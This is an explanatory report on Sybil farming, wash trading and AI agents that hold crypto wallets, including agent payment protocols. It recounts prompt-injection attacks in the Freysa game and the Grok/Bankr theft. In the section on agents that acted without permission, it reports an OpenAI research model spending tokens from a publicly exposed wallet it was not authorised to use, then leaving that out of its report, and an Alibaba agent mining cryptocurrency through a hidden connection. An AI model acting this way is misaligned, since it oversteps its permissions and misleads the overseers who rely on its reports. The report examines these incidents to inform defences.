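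LayerZero carried 348,000 messages on the day before the snapshot and 31,000 on 17 June. The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024) attributes the fall to farmers leaving. Of the six million wallets that had used LayerZero, 1.28 million qualified for tokens. Daily messages returned to 300,000 late in the week of the token's launch. This is weak evidence of lasting demand, because people had new tokens to move and LayerZero's plan for more rewards over the next three years gave farmers a reason to come back.

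LayerZero also required everyone to donate $0.10 for each token they claimed, around 3% of the token's price of about $3. The donations raised money for Ethereum's developers but did nothing to discourage splitting, because a thousand small wallets paid the same total as one large wallet with the same number of tokens.

### ZKsync pays for balances

In June 2024, ZKsync announced that it would give 17.5% of its tokens to 695,232 wallets, with a general limit of 100,000 tokens each. It changed what it rewarded by basing the size of a user's reward largely on how much money the wallet had held on ZKsync over the previous year. A user's wallet had to meet at least one of seven conditions to qualify, but extra transactions did not increase its reward. This tended to favor ordinary users, because most people keep their money in a few wallets, while a farmer with 1,000 wallets usually keeps very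 little in each.

Splitting money among wallets gained nothing under this rule, and ZKsync's minimum payout penalized it. In one of ZK Nation's examples, a wallet that held $50 on average received 1,040 tokens, while a wallet that held $30 received nothing because the 340 tokens it earned were below the minimum of 450.

Other parts of the formula could also be exploited. The limit of 100,000 tokens gave very rich users a reason to split their money between wallets. ZKsync also multiplied rewards for wallets that held certain *NFTs* (non-fungible tokens, which are unique and usually linked to an image). A $50 wallet with one of these NFTs received 5,239 tokens, five times as much as the same wallet without one. A farmer who guessed the right collections could have bought an NFT for every wallet.

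Batycka reports in *zkSync faces community backlash over lack of anti-Sybil measures in ZK airdrop* that critics complained ZKsync had done too little to keep out Sybils. ZK Nation replied that it had deliberately chosen a lenient filter to avoid accusing honest people. It also conceded that basing rewards on balances excluded some real users who had little money.

### Quadratic funding

Fake identities are even more valuable in *quadratic funding*, a way of dividing money among projects that the public supports with donations. If a project's donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project should receive

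(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

A central fund pays the difference between this amount and the donations. This is meant to reward broad support, so many small gifts attract more money than one large gift.

If one wallet donates $100, the formula yields (√100)² = $100, and the fund adds nothing. If 100 wallets donate $1 each, it yields (100 × √1)² = $10,000, and the fund adds $9,900. Splitting a donation equally among *n* wallets multiplies the formula's result by *n*. If the project's owner controls the wallets, the owner also gets the original $100 back.

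A real fund has limited money, which caps the loss. Suppose a fund has $10,000, and an honest project has received $10 from each of 50 people, which entitles it to $24,500 under the formula. If the fund pays out in proportion to such entitlements, the fake project spends $50 on 100 wallets, at 50 cents each, and gets about $2,880. The honest project gets $7,120 instead of the full $10,000.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) proposed quadratic funding and named fraud and collusion as the method's main weaknesses. It recommended verifying identities, auditing small groups that attract large sums, and imposing penalties much larger than the amount stolen, because most fraud would go undetected.

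Gitcoin, which uses quadratic funding to support open-source software, built Gitcoin Passport to verify identities. Passport scores each user on evidence of being a distinct person, such as linked social media accounts or a certain amount of ether. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes Passport as preventing Sybil attacks, apart from collusion. *New Online Communities* (2023), however, argues that such systems resist Sybils only to the extent that they require proof of belonging to a group.

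It is unclear how many fake donors Passport has stopped. Nansen rejected 40% of the Linea wallets that had passed a different identity check, which is discouraging. Messias and colleagues also note that many projects rely on the same few identity services. A farmer can therefore build a convincing identity once and use it to collect from many projects.

Identity checks can't stop collusion between real people. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two people who each run a project and agree to support each other. If each has $100 and gives $50 to each project, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200, and each person comes out $100 ahead. If one keeps the agreement and the other gives nothing, the one who kept it loses $50. But projects can enter every Gitcoin round, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect no help next time.

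Voting systems that count the square root of each person's tokens have the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates that an attacker could match Uniswap's honest voters with about $75,000 spread across many wallets, compared with about $300 million under ordinary token voting. If each wallet costs *c* to set up, a dollar buys at most 1/(2√*c*) votes, a limit reached by putting *c* dollars of tokens in each wallet. A fixed list of voters prevents attackers from gaining votes by adding wallets. Optimism uses such a list to award grants, but *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that under quadratic voting, two listed voters could still collude and each gain about 41% more influence.

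### Paying people to trade

Other services rewarded trading volume, which one person can produce by trading between two wallets. LooksRare, a marketplace for NFTs, opened on 10 January 2022 and paid buyers and sellers in its own token, LOOKS. NFT wash trading peaked the next day, according to *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023). Nearly 93% of transactions in the most affected collection took place on LooksRare.

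One NFT sold on LooksRare for 91 ETH, and the buyer and seller each received about $3,500 worth of LOOKS. Someone who controlled both wallets would earn about $7,000, less the marketplace's fee and gas. NFTs are convenient for wash trading because each is unique, so a trader can ask a price so high that nobody else will buy it.

*A Game of NFTs* (2022) subtracted fees from rewards for 457 wash-trading operations on LooksRare and 113 on its competitor Rarible. Almost 80% of the operations on LooksRare and more than 93% of those on Rarible made a profit. LooksRare raised its fees and limited how many tokens it gave out each day, but many people kept wash trading, according to *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022).

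Higher fees were unlikely to stop wash trading. A fee makes wash trading unprofitable only when it exceeds the reward, but honest traders pay the same fee, so a fee that high also removes any incentive the reward gave them to trade there.

### Faked volume for sale

Some firms faked trading volume for clients who wanted to deceive investors. In October 2024, US prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies, including four *market makers*, firms whose legitimate business is standing ready to buy and sell a token. Investigators seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that had wash traded about 60 tokens, according to *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

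To catch them, the FBI had created its own cryptocurrency company and token, NexFundAI, and looked for firms that would sell it fake trading volume. An employee of the market maker CLS Global explained on video calls that its algorithm traded with itself from multiple wallets "so it's not visible," and added, "I know that it's wash trading." Another firm, MyTrade, had a dashboard where clients could choose their daily amount of fake volume.

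Clients wanted trading volume because exchanges often required it before listing a token, and because a busy market attracts buyers. A third firm, Gotbit, kept spreadsheets comparing the volume it created with genuine volume. The undercover operation gave prosecutors evidence of intent, which the ledger can't provide. In addition, the victims were human investors who relied on the false figures, whereas the false fields in the Peraire-Bueno case went to software that ignored them.

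CLS Global pleaded guilty and had to pay $428,059, according to *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* (2025). Gotbit forfeited about $23 million and had to stop operating, and its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, received eight months in prison. These penalties may not have exceeded the profits. *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "Gotbit" and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation* (2025) notes that Gotbit collected tens of millions of dollars from clients between 2018 and 2024.

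In March 2026, federal prosecutors in California announced charges against ten more people from four firms, including Gotbit, according to the IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026). Federal agents had again created tokens as bait.

### Did the farmers cheat anyone?

Airdrop farmers can argue that they supplied the activity projects wanted to buy. Arbitrum gave a point for making more than 100 transactions, whatever their purpose. Farmers paid fees on their transactions, and projects readily quoted the resulting usage totals. LayerZero opened its announcement about farmers by saying that almost six million wallets had used its service.

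An earlier model by Yaish and Livshits, summarized by Messias and colleagues, gives this defence some theoretical support. People prefer busy platforms, so farmers' activity can attract honest users who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The project can limit its losses to farmers by dividing a fixed total of tokens equally among recipients.

Whether farming helps a platform depends on what the farmers do there. Someone who deposits tokens in an exchange's pool gives other traders better prices, even if they only want the reward, but someone who sends a cent back and forth between two networks does nothing for other users. The lasting rise in assets on Arbitrum is the best evidence that farming can help a platform.

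Farming also costs other people money. If X-explore's estimate for Arbitrum is right, excluding the remaining Sybils and sharing out their tokens would have given everyone else about 28% more. People who bought tokens because a network seemed popular may also have paid too much. The projects shared responsibility for that, since they knew many of their users were fake and often benefited from the inflated numbers.

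## Language-model agents with wallets, 2024 to 2026

A farming script makes only the payments its author wrote into it. In 2024, developers began connecting wallets to language models and letting the model's output determine when to pay and whom. Dogetipbot had searched comments for a command and ignored everything else. A language model has no such filter between its instructions and the web pages, emails and replies it works from, which all reach it as text, so any of that text might cause it to move money. In *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator.

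An agent's code also reveals much less than a bot's about when it will send money. The code shows which tools the model can use, such as a function that sends tokens, and any limits the programmer put on them. But the model's output determines when a tool is used, and that output depends on billions of numbers set during training, so owners and thieves both have to test messages to find out which ones trigger a payment.

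### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the first famous AI agent with a wallet, was less independent than its reputation suggested. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey built the chatbot on the language model Llama 70b and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of another model, Claude Opus, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. It began posting on X in June 2024. On 9 July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted. In October a meme coin called GOAT appeared and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Within days, all the GOAT coins in existence were worth a total of $225 million on paper.

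Ayrey said that neither he nor Truth Terminal created GOAT, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024), which corrected a popular story that an AI had taken Andreessen's money and launched a coin that made it rich. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) agree in *Truth Terminal*, where they credit an anonymous developer. Ayrey could change the chatbot's code or shut it down at any time. He also checked its replies for "isms and infohazards" before posting them, as International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports.

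Protos concludes that Andreessen really gave the money to a person. The case is good evidence that a chatbot's posts can influence what people buy, but it is little evidence of how a model behaves when it controls the payments itself.

### A prize for talking a model into paying

In Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, a model controlled a pot of cryptocurrency under instructions not to send the money to anyone under any circumstances. Players paid to send it messages, and anyone who persuaded it to release the pot could keep the money. The first message cost $10, and each later message cost about 0.78% more than the one before, up to a limit of $4,500. Seventy percent of each fee went into the pot, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024).

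Within a week, 195 players had sent 482 messages. Some pretended to be security auditors, and one argued that paying out would build trust between people and machines. The winner told the model that its function for approving payouts was meant for money coming in, then offered to donate $100. The model called the function and sent the winner the whole pot of $47,316.

In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Willison (2024) described the game as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. He noted that anyone could inspect the code and the model's instructions. Although players could read both, 481 messages failed.

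The model refused more than 99.7% of the messages and still lost all the money. By the end, a message cost $444, less than 1% of the pot, so another attempt was worthwhile for anyone who thought they had at least a 1% chance of winning. An agent that reads public posts is more exposed, because attackers can usually try for free.

Freysa's rule against paying was only a sentence in the model's instructions. The winner got around it by changing how the model interpreted "approve", without changing the rule itself. A limit written into the contract that held the pot would have blocked this trick, but it would also have made the game impossible to win.

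### A disputed loss at AIXBT

In March 2025, AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ETH, worth around $100,000. Its wallet sent the money to an attacker after two "malicious replies." The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), published the same day, suggested that the attacker had used social media posts to coax the agent into paying. But the agent's maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, said that someone had broken into its control dashboard and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation."

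Both accounts could be partly true, because someone with access to the dashboard might have used it to put the replies in front of the agent. The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, which fits a break-in, since those steps would do little to stop an agent from believing what strangers told it. But 0rxbt had a reason to defend the agent's judgment, because people bought AIXBT's token to get access to its analysis, and the token fell by more than 21% that day. Nobody can settle the question from the ledger, because the transfer would look the same either way.

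The money came from what AIXBT called its "simulation wallet," which it used to build model portfolios and which held $100,000 of real money. Whatever the cause, the loss would have been smaller if the wallet had held less.

### How Grok got a wallet and lost the money

The 2026 theft from a wallet belonging to Grok is much better documented. Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. Bankr is a separate service that lets people launch tokens and send money by writing to its X account, Bankrbot. When an X account first interacts with Bankr, the service opens a wallet for it and links the wallet to the account's X login through a company called Privy.

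In early March 2025, a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a token that Bankrbot could create. Grok proposed "DebtReliefBot," or DRB, and Bankr treated the reply as a request to launch it. Launching a token required 5 million of Bankr's own tokens, so someone from Bankr's community sent enough of them to Grok's new wallet. Other users then got Grok to launch 16 more. The wallet was entitled to a share of the trading fees on these tokens, and it soon had more than $500,000, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025).

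Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, stopped Bankr from responding to Grok that month. "Grok was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet," Deployer told The Block. But Bankr later rewrote its agent from scratch and left out that restriction.

On 4 May 2026, someone took advantage of this:

1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet an NFT that worked as a Bankr membership and reportedly expanded what the wallet could do.
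2. The attacker posted a disguised payment instruction on X and got Grok to repeat it in plain words.
3. Bankr read Grok's public reply as an order from the wallet's owner.
4. Bankr sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

The transfer is on the public ledger, but the evidence for the second step is weaker. The attacker's post was gone by the time reporters looked for it, so CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed it from what other users had written.

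The tokens were worth about $174,000 at the time, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. The attacker's X profile was gone within minutes of the theft.

About 80% of the money was returned. Some reports described part of the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force called it all theft, saying the attacker offered to return the 80% only after members of the token's community had obtained the attacker's personal details. If that is right, the money was returned because the attacker had been careless about hiding their identity, and future victims can't count on that.

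### Who had authority over the wallet

The fault was that Bankr treated a chatbot's public replies as authorized orders to pay. Most parts of the system worked as designed. Grok answered a user, X correctly showed that the reply came from Grok's account, and the blockchain accepted a valid signature. Nobody stole a private key or found a bug in a smart contract.

It wasn't clear who owned the money. Bankr said that it didn't hold the wallet's keys and that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet." The account belongs to xAI, but according to Deployer nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The money had come from people trading tokens that strangers had got Grok to launch. The attacker later returned 80% of it to Bankr, and Deployer said the rest was a matter to discuss with the DRB community.

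It was also too easy to give the wallet instructions. The thieves who robbed Tippr's users in 2017 first had to break into Reddit accounts, whereas Grok's attacker only had to write to Grok. xAI kept control of the account's password, but anyone on X could influence what the account posted. A login can establish which account sent a message, but not whether the message was an order, and most messages from a chatbot that replies to everyone are answers to somebody's question.

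The membership NFT was a weak safeguard for a similar reason. A wallet can't block incoming tokens, so if holding a token unlocks new powers, any outsider can unlock them by sending that token. Someone had already done this to Grok's wallet in March 2025, when they sent it the tokens it needed to launch DRB.

Only Bankr had ever tried to stop a payment. CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation describes controls such as read-only access and lists of approved recipients. Those controls help if an owner turns them on, but Grok's wallet had no owner who would do that. Someone at xAI could perhaps have logged in with Grok's account and changed the settings, if anyone there had considered the wallet their responsibility.

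After the theft, Bankr restored its block on Grok in a stricter form. It also pointed owners to optional controls, including a switch that stops posts on X from triggering payments. The block should prevent a repeat through Grok, but it doesn't cover other chatbots that post publicly and have Bankr wallets. CryptoSlate recommends that code outside the model check the recipient, token and amount before anyone signs a transaction. A modest spending cap or a list of approved recipients would have helped here, no matter how well the attacker disguised the message.

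A later breach affected 14 Bankr wallets. It was a different kind of failure, and the block on Grok was no defence against it.

### A gift of 53 million tokens

Agents can also lose money without an attacker. On 20 February 2026 the developer Nik Pash announced that he had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde, whose goal was to make $1 million, a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency, and told it to make no mistakes. Pash worked at OpenAI, but SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes the agent as his own experiment. He wrote that he had focused more on giving it desires and autonomy than on guardrails.

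Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and assigned its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help, usually with an insult. One X user asked for 4 SOL, saying an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send about $300 worth of its token but sent all 53 million it had, worth about $441,000 at the market price.

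Pash later explained that the agent's software had crashed because the name of one of its tools was too long, which prevented the agent from saving information from that conversation. After a restart, it still had its personality and long-term notes, but no record that it already owned a large stock of tokens. It bought a small amount to give away, then checked its balance, which was about 52 million tokens. It treated the entire balance as the new purchase and sent it all.

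Dogetipbot kept each user's balance in a database, so a restart would not have erased it. Lobstar Wilde's record of its own money was partly text in a conversation, and when that text was lost, the model replaced it with a plausible guess. The resulting payment was more than a thousand times the intended size, and ordinary software could have blocked it with a $1,000 limit on each transfer.

The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000, less than a tenth of their paper value, probably because selling so many at once pushed the price down. Headlines about a $441,000 loss therefore overstate how much the agent could have raised by selling them.

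Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The attention helped the agent, whose wallet reportedly rose back above $300,000 within days, largely through trading fees. Pash's explanation is detailed and plausible, but he is the main source for it. The request that set off the mistake probably relied on a false story, but it was for about $300, so it can't explain the size of the payment.

### Agents that acted without permission

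In a case at OpenAI, an agent with no wallet of its own used someone else's. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model was working to get a cryptocurrency trading app running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Sepolia charges a transaction fee, called gas, in test tokens that have no market value and that developers can normally get for free. OpenAI had given the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens.

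*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that after failing to obtain free tokens, the model wrote a script that checked 362 addresses linked to published *recovery phrases*. A recovery phrase is a set of words that anyone can use to recreate a wallet's private key. The model found an address with enough tokens, paid its fees from it and finished the task.

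The model's logs show that it considered whether it was allowed to do this. It decided that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out thirteen weeks later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

"Robbed" is a strong word for taking free test tokens from an address whose key was public. The model may well have been right that nobody would be hurt, but OpenAI was concerned that it had substituted its own judgment about harm "for the account holder's permission." The tokens were worthless because Sepolia is a test network. The same script would work on the main Ethereum network, where the tokens are worth money and people sometimes publish their keys by accident. It is unclear whether a model would make the same choice there, since the tokens' lack of value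 was one of this model's reasons.

The omission from the agent's report may be the more serious problem. People who give agents long tasks often rely on the agent's own summary, and this summary gave no reason to look further. OpenAI says it has since added protections to keep models off the internet in similar tests and expanded its monitoring to alert security staff if a model goes online without permission.

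Another agent, ROME, tried to make money rather than spend it. Researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba were training it to write code and use tools through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

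The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations continued, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs, it found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the agent, reports that the agent had used the servers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network, without being instructed to do either.

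Matching the two sets of logs makes an outside attack much less likely, but it doesn't explain why the agent started mining. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of the training, which suggests that mining somehow served the agent's goal. But it also says the tasks didn't require mining. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the trigger is unclear and suggests the agent may have learned about mining from its training data.

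In both cases, people discovered what the agent had done from records that the agent hadn't written for them. The firewall caught ROME during training. OpenAI had the evidence in its logs from the first day but didn't examine it until September.

### Sorting the cases by cause

The incidents fall into four groups. Most of the explanations come from people with a stake in them, so the table lists the source of each.

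| Cause | Case | What the agent lost or used | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deceived the software | Freysa | $47,316 prize | Public code and messages |
| Someone deceived the software | Grok and Bankr | Tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 | Bankr's founder and other X users |
| The agent made a mistake | Lobstar Wilde | Tokens that sold for about $40,000 | The agent's developer |
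| The agent acted without permission | OpenAI's research model | Test tokens with no market value | OpenAI, from its logs |
| The agent acted without permission | ROME | Computing power | Its developers, from firewall and training logs |
| Someone broke in | AIXBT | About $100,000 in ether | The agent's maintainer, though The Block suspected deception |

The breach of 14 Bankr wallets belongs in the last group. Some of the other placements are debatable. Grok may only have repeated a message in plainer words, in which case Bankr was the one deceived. OpenAI's model broke the rules to finish its task, while ROME's mining had no obvious connection to its task.

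The groups need different remedies. A spending cap would have reduced the losses from deception and from Lobstar Wilde's mistake, and it can limit losses from a break-in if the intruder cannot raise it. But a cap on an agent's own wallet doesn't help when the agent takes money from someone else's wallet, as OpenAI's model did, or mines new coins. Those cases call for limits on what the agent can reach over the network and for people who check what it has done.

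Better models may not help equally with all four. A more capable model should be harder to fool and less likely to misread its balance, but it may also be better at finding a funded wallet when it needs one.

### What publicized incidents can't show

None of this shows how often agents lose or misuse money. The two main public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports. *Incident 1556* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry on the Grok theft, cites two news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news sources. Neither database is likely to include an agent that wastes $80 on the wrong purchase, or a larger loss that a company covers without disclosing it.

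The cases that do appear are unusual. Several took place on X, where thousands of people could watch, and the one involving a lobster, a sick uncle and $441,000 was bound to attract reporters. The OpenAI case became public only because OpenAI audited its old runs and published what it found. A company that never audits its agents would have no such incidents to list. OpenAI's list, which covers much more than payments, had reached 19 incidents by October 2026, according to Grigera Naón.

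The databases also tend to record harm that has already happened rather than risk. In *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), the OECD classed the events that gave Grok its wallet as background information because it saw no evidence of harm. In *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, it classed the theft as an incident, although the attacker used much the same weakness that had let strangers launch tokens through Grok a year earlier.

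Database entries are also hard to sort by cause. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says that Lobstar Wilde misinterpreted a request for a small donation, but according to Pash, it understood the request and was wrong about its balance. The monitor labels its summary as AI-generated, and someone counting causes from such summaries would record the wrong cause for this case.

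Even with a complete list of losses, calculating a loss rate would require knowing how many agents hold money and how many payments they make. Ten thefts in a year would be alarming among 1,000 agents but reassuring among 10 million. The ledger can't be used to count agents because it doesn't identify them.

Freysa is the exception, with one successful attack in 482 recorded attempts. But that figure comes from one model, one set of instructions and players who paid up to $444 a message to try to beat it. An agent that handles invoices might face no attacks for months, then one from somebody who has practised on a copy of it.

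## Payment rails built for agents, 2025 and 2026

Public replies could trigger transfers from Grok's wallet, and Lobstar Wilde's had no limit on what it could send. In 2025 and 2026, companies designed *payment rails* for AI agents. Payment rails are the rules and systems for authorizing, carrying and settling a payment. Some let an agent buy groceries or plane tickets for a person, usually with a card. Others let one program pay another a cent or less for a piece of data. Cards are badly suited to such small payments because, as Visa points out, a fixed card fee would far exceed the payment.

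### A one-cent purchase through x402

Web servers answer every request with a numeric code, such as 404 when a page doesn't exist. In 1997 engineers reserved the code 402 for "Payment Required," but websites had no standard way to collect the money. Coinbase launched the x402 protocol in May 2025 to provide one, and later handed the protocol to the x402 Foundation. The foundation began operating in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

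The current rules, *x402 Specification v2*, include the example of a server that charges 10,000 units of USDC for market data. A unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the price is one cent. The purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent requests the data. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay. Nobody has lost anything yet, but a dishonest server can name any price it likes.
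2. The agent signs an authorization that contains both addresses, the amount, a period of validity (65 seconds in the example) and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The buyer loses money if the agent agrees to a bad price or a bad seller.
3. The server sends the authorization to a facilitator, which checks the signature, the time and the buyer's balance, compares the payment with the terms, and simulates the transfer. If the facilitator approves a worthless payment, the seller may work for nothing.
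4. The server prepares the data. The seller bears this cost if the payment later fails.
5. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the gas. If the transfer fails, the facilitator still loses the gas.
6. The server delivers the data. The buyer has already paid, so the buyer loses the cent if the data is wrong or never arrives.

The cent moves directly from the buyer's wallet to the seller's, and the facilitator never holds it. Coinbase's *FAQ* asks what stops a facilitator from stealing money or lying about settlement, and says that any change to the payment would invalidate the buyer's signature. That prevents theft from the buyer, but a dishonest facilitator could still tell a seller that a payment had settled when it hadn't, and the seller would find out only by checking the blockchain.

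A card payment also begins with a check and ends with a transfer, as Wang, Yang and colleagues explain in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026). But a bank sets the money aside for the shop when it approves a card purchase, whereas a facilitator's check doesn't reserve any money. By the time the facilitator submits the payment, the buyer may have spent the money elsewhere or the authorization may have expired.

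Sellers can protect themselves by delivering only after settlement. However, a guide from Monad, a blockchain that supports x402, shows the server delivering after it checks the payment but before it settles. A seller who does this risks only a cent's worth of data on each sale, but a dishonest buyer can cheat many times.

Coinbase explains that blockchain payments are final, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller sends a new payment. The x402 specification leaves the buyer's budget entirely to whoever builds the agent, and this omission caused the protocol's most serious known risk to buyers.

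### Paying by the session

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, appeared in March 2026. It also starts with a 402 reply but needs no separate facilitator. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, MPP's main addition is the *session*, in which an agent makes many payments but the blockchain records only two transactions, one to open the session and one to settle it.

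Suppose an agent expects to make about 1,000 requests at one cent each. It locks $20 in a smart contract and, with each request, signs a voucher for the total it owes so far ($0.01, then $0.02, and so on). After 1,000 requests, the seller submits only the last voucher and collects $10, and the other $10 goes back to the agent. If the seller stopped delivering, the agent would stop signing and lose about a cent.

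The deposit also caps spending, since the seller can't collect more than $20 however many vouchers the agent signs by mistake. But the agent can still open another session. Coinbase now offers a similar option for x402, called batch settlement, which can combine thousands of payments into one blockchain transaction. MPP also accepts cards and bitcoin, so what happens after a bad purchase depends on how the agent paid.

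### Permission in advance

A valid x402 signature proves that someone with the wallet's key approved a payment, but not that the wallet's owner wanted it. One solution is to ask the owner every time. Base MCP, which connects agents to wallets on Base, has done this since it launched in May 2026. CryptoSlate calculates that five to fifteen seconds of a person's attention, at $25 an hour, costs between 3 and 10 cents, so asking permission to buy one cent's worth of data costs more than the data.

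Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the owner give permission in advance by signing a *mandate*, a statement of what the agent may buy, on what conditions and up to what amount. The AP2 specification describes a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. For example, someone who wants an agent to buy two concert tickets while they are away could sign mandates that name the event and the acceptable sellers, set a limit of $200, and expire on Friday.

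When the agent finds tickets, the seller signs the details of the order. The agent presents the matching mandates, and the companies handling the payment check them before releasing the money. The record also includes receipts for the order and the payment. If the owner later complains, each side can show what the owner permitted and what the agent bought. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with another shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

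In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the owner is absent. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), Mastercard contributed its own framework, Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-resistant record linking a purchase to what the user authorized. Mastercard and Visa members chair the group turning these contributions into a standard, so AP2 could still change substantially.

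A mandate limits bad purchases but doesn't prevent all of them. If an approved seller's page tricks the agent into paying $200 for two $60 tickets, the purchase still meets every condition the owner signed. The software that checks mandates can also be faulty. A researcher at Ariel University found 14 vulnerabilities in Google's sample code for version 0.2.0, including weak checks on who would receive a payment, according to Antipov's *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (2026) on the Russian site SecurityLab. Eleven also affected other versions of the code or followed from the protocol itself. A more capable model wouldn't fix these flaws, because they are outside the model.

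### Checkout in a conversation and the card networks

OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. It lets a shopper buy something without leaving a conversation with ChatGPT or another assistant. Once the shopper confirms the order, the assistant sends the shop a payment token that works only at that shop and only up to a set amount. The shop charges the token, ships the goods and handles returns. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online guide to AP2, ACP began with only one payment method, Stripe's, while AP2 works with many.

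ACP leaves the decision to buy to the shopper, which makes it less autonomous than the other rails but harder to abuse. An instruction planted on a product page might influence what the assistant recommends, but the shopper would still see the order before paying.

The card networks are adapting their existing payment systems. Visa Intelligent Commerce gives agents a substitute for the card number and adds spending controls. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their web requests so that shops can tell recognized agents from unknown bots. Because these purchases are still card payments, buyers can ask their bank to reverse them.

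It is unclear how well that will work. Visa acknowledges that banks wrote their dispute rules for people who place one order at a time, and there is no settled way to undo a bad payment when agents pay other agents in a chain. It also isn't obvious whether the user, the agent's operator, the model's developer or the shop should pay when someone tricks an agent.

### ERC-8004 and the reputation of strangers

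An agent that buys from an unfamiliar seller needs some reason to trust it. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard from August 2025, provides public records for this purpose but doesn't handle payments. It has three registries, each a smart contract:

| Registry | What it records | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An NFT for each agent, linked to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it | Checking who owns the agent and whether it can do what the file claims |
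| Reputation | Scores and comments from the agent's customers | Deciding which reviewers to believe and how to combine their scores |
| Validation | Requests to check an agent's work, and the checker's score from 0 to 100 | Choosing competent checkers, paying them and penalizing bad ones |

The identity registry proves that the same owner controls an entry from one day to the next, until the owner sells it. Each entry is a transferable NFT, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good reputation along with it. One person can also register many agents.

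An agent's owner can't review it from the address that owns it, but can open another address and review it from there. The standard's designers acknowledge this and expect others to build services that filter out fake reviews. Validation could provide better evidence, since a checker might rerun the agent's work instead of giving an opinion. That helps only if the checker is competent and independent of the agent, and the registry can't establish either.

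### How the rails compare

The x402 column describes its usual form, in which an agent pays in stablecoins.

| | x402 | MPP | AP2 | ACP | Card networks' agent schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money before payment? | The agent's wallet provider or owner | The same, or a smart contract during a session | Depends on the payment method | Usually the buyer's bank | The buyer's bank |
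| What proves the user's consent? | Only the wallet's signature | The wallet's signature or a card token | A signed mandate | The shopper's confirmation | A card token with limits, or a record such as Verifiable Intent |
| Can the buyer reverse a payment? | No | Not if it was in stablecoins | Depends on the payment method | Often, under card rules | Often, under card rules |
| What identifies the agent? | A wallet address | A wallet address or payment token | A key linked to the mandate | The assistant's operator | A signature that the network recognizes |
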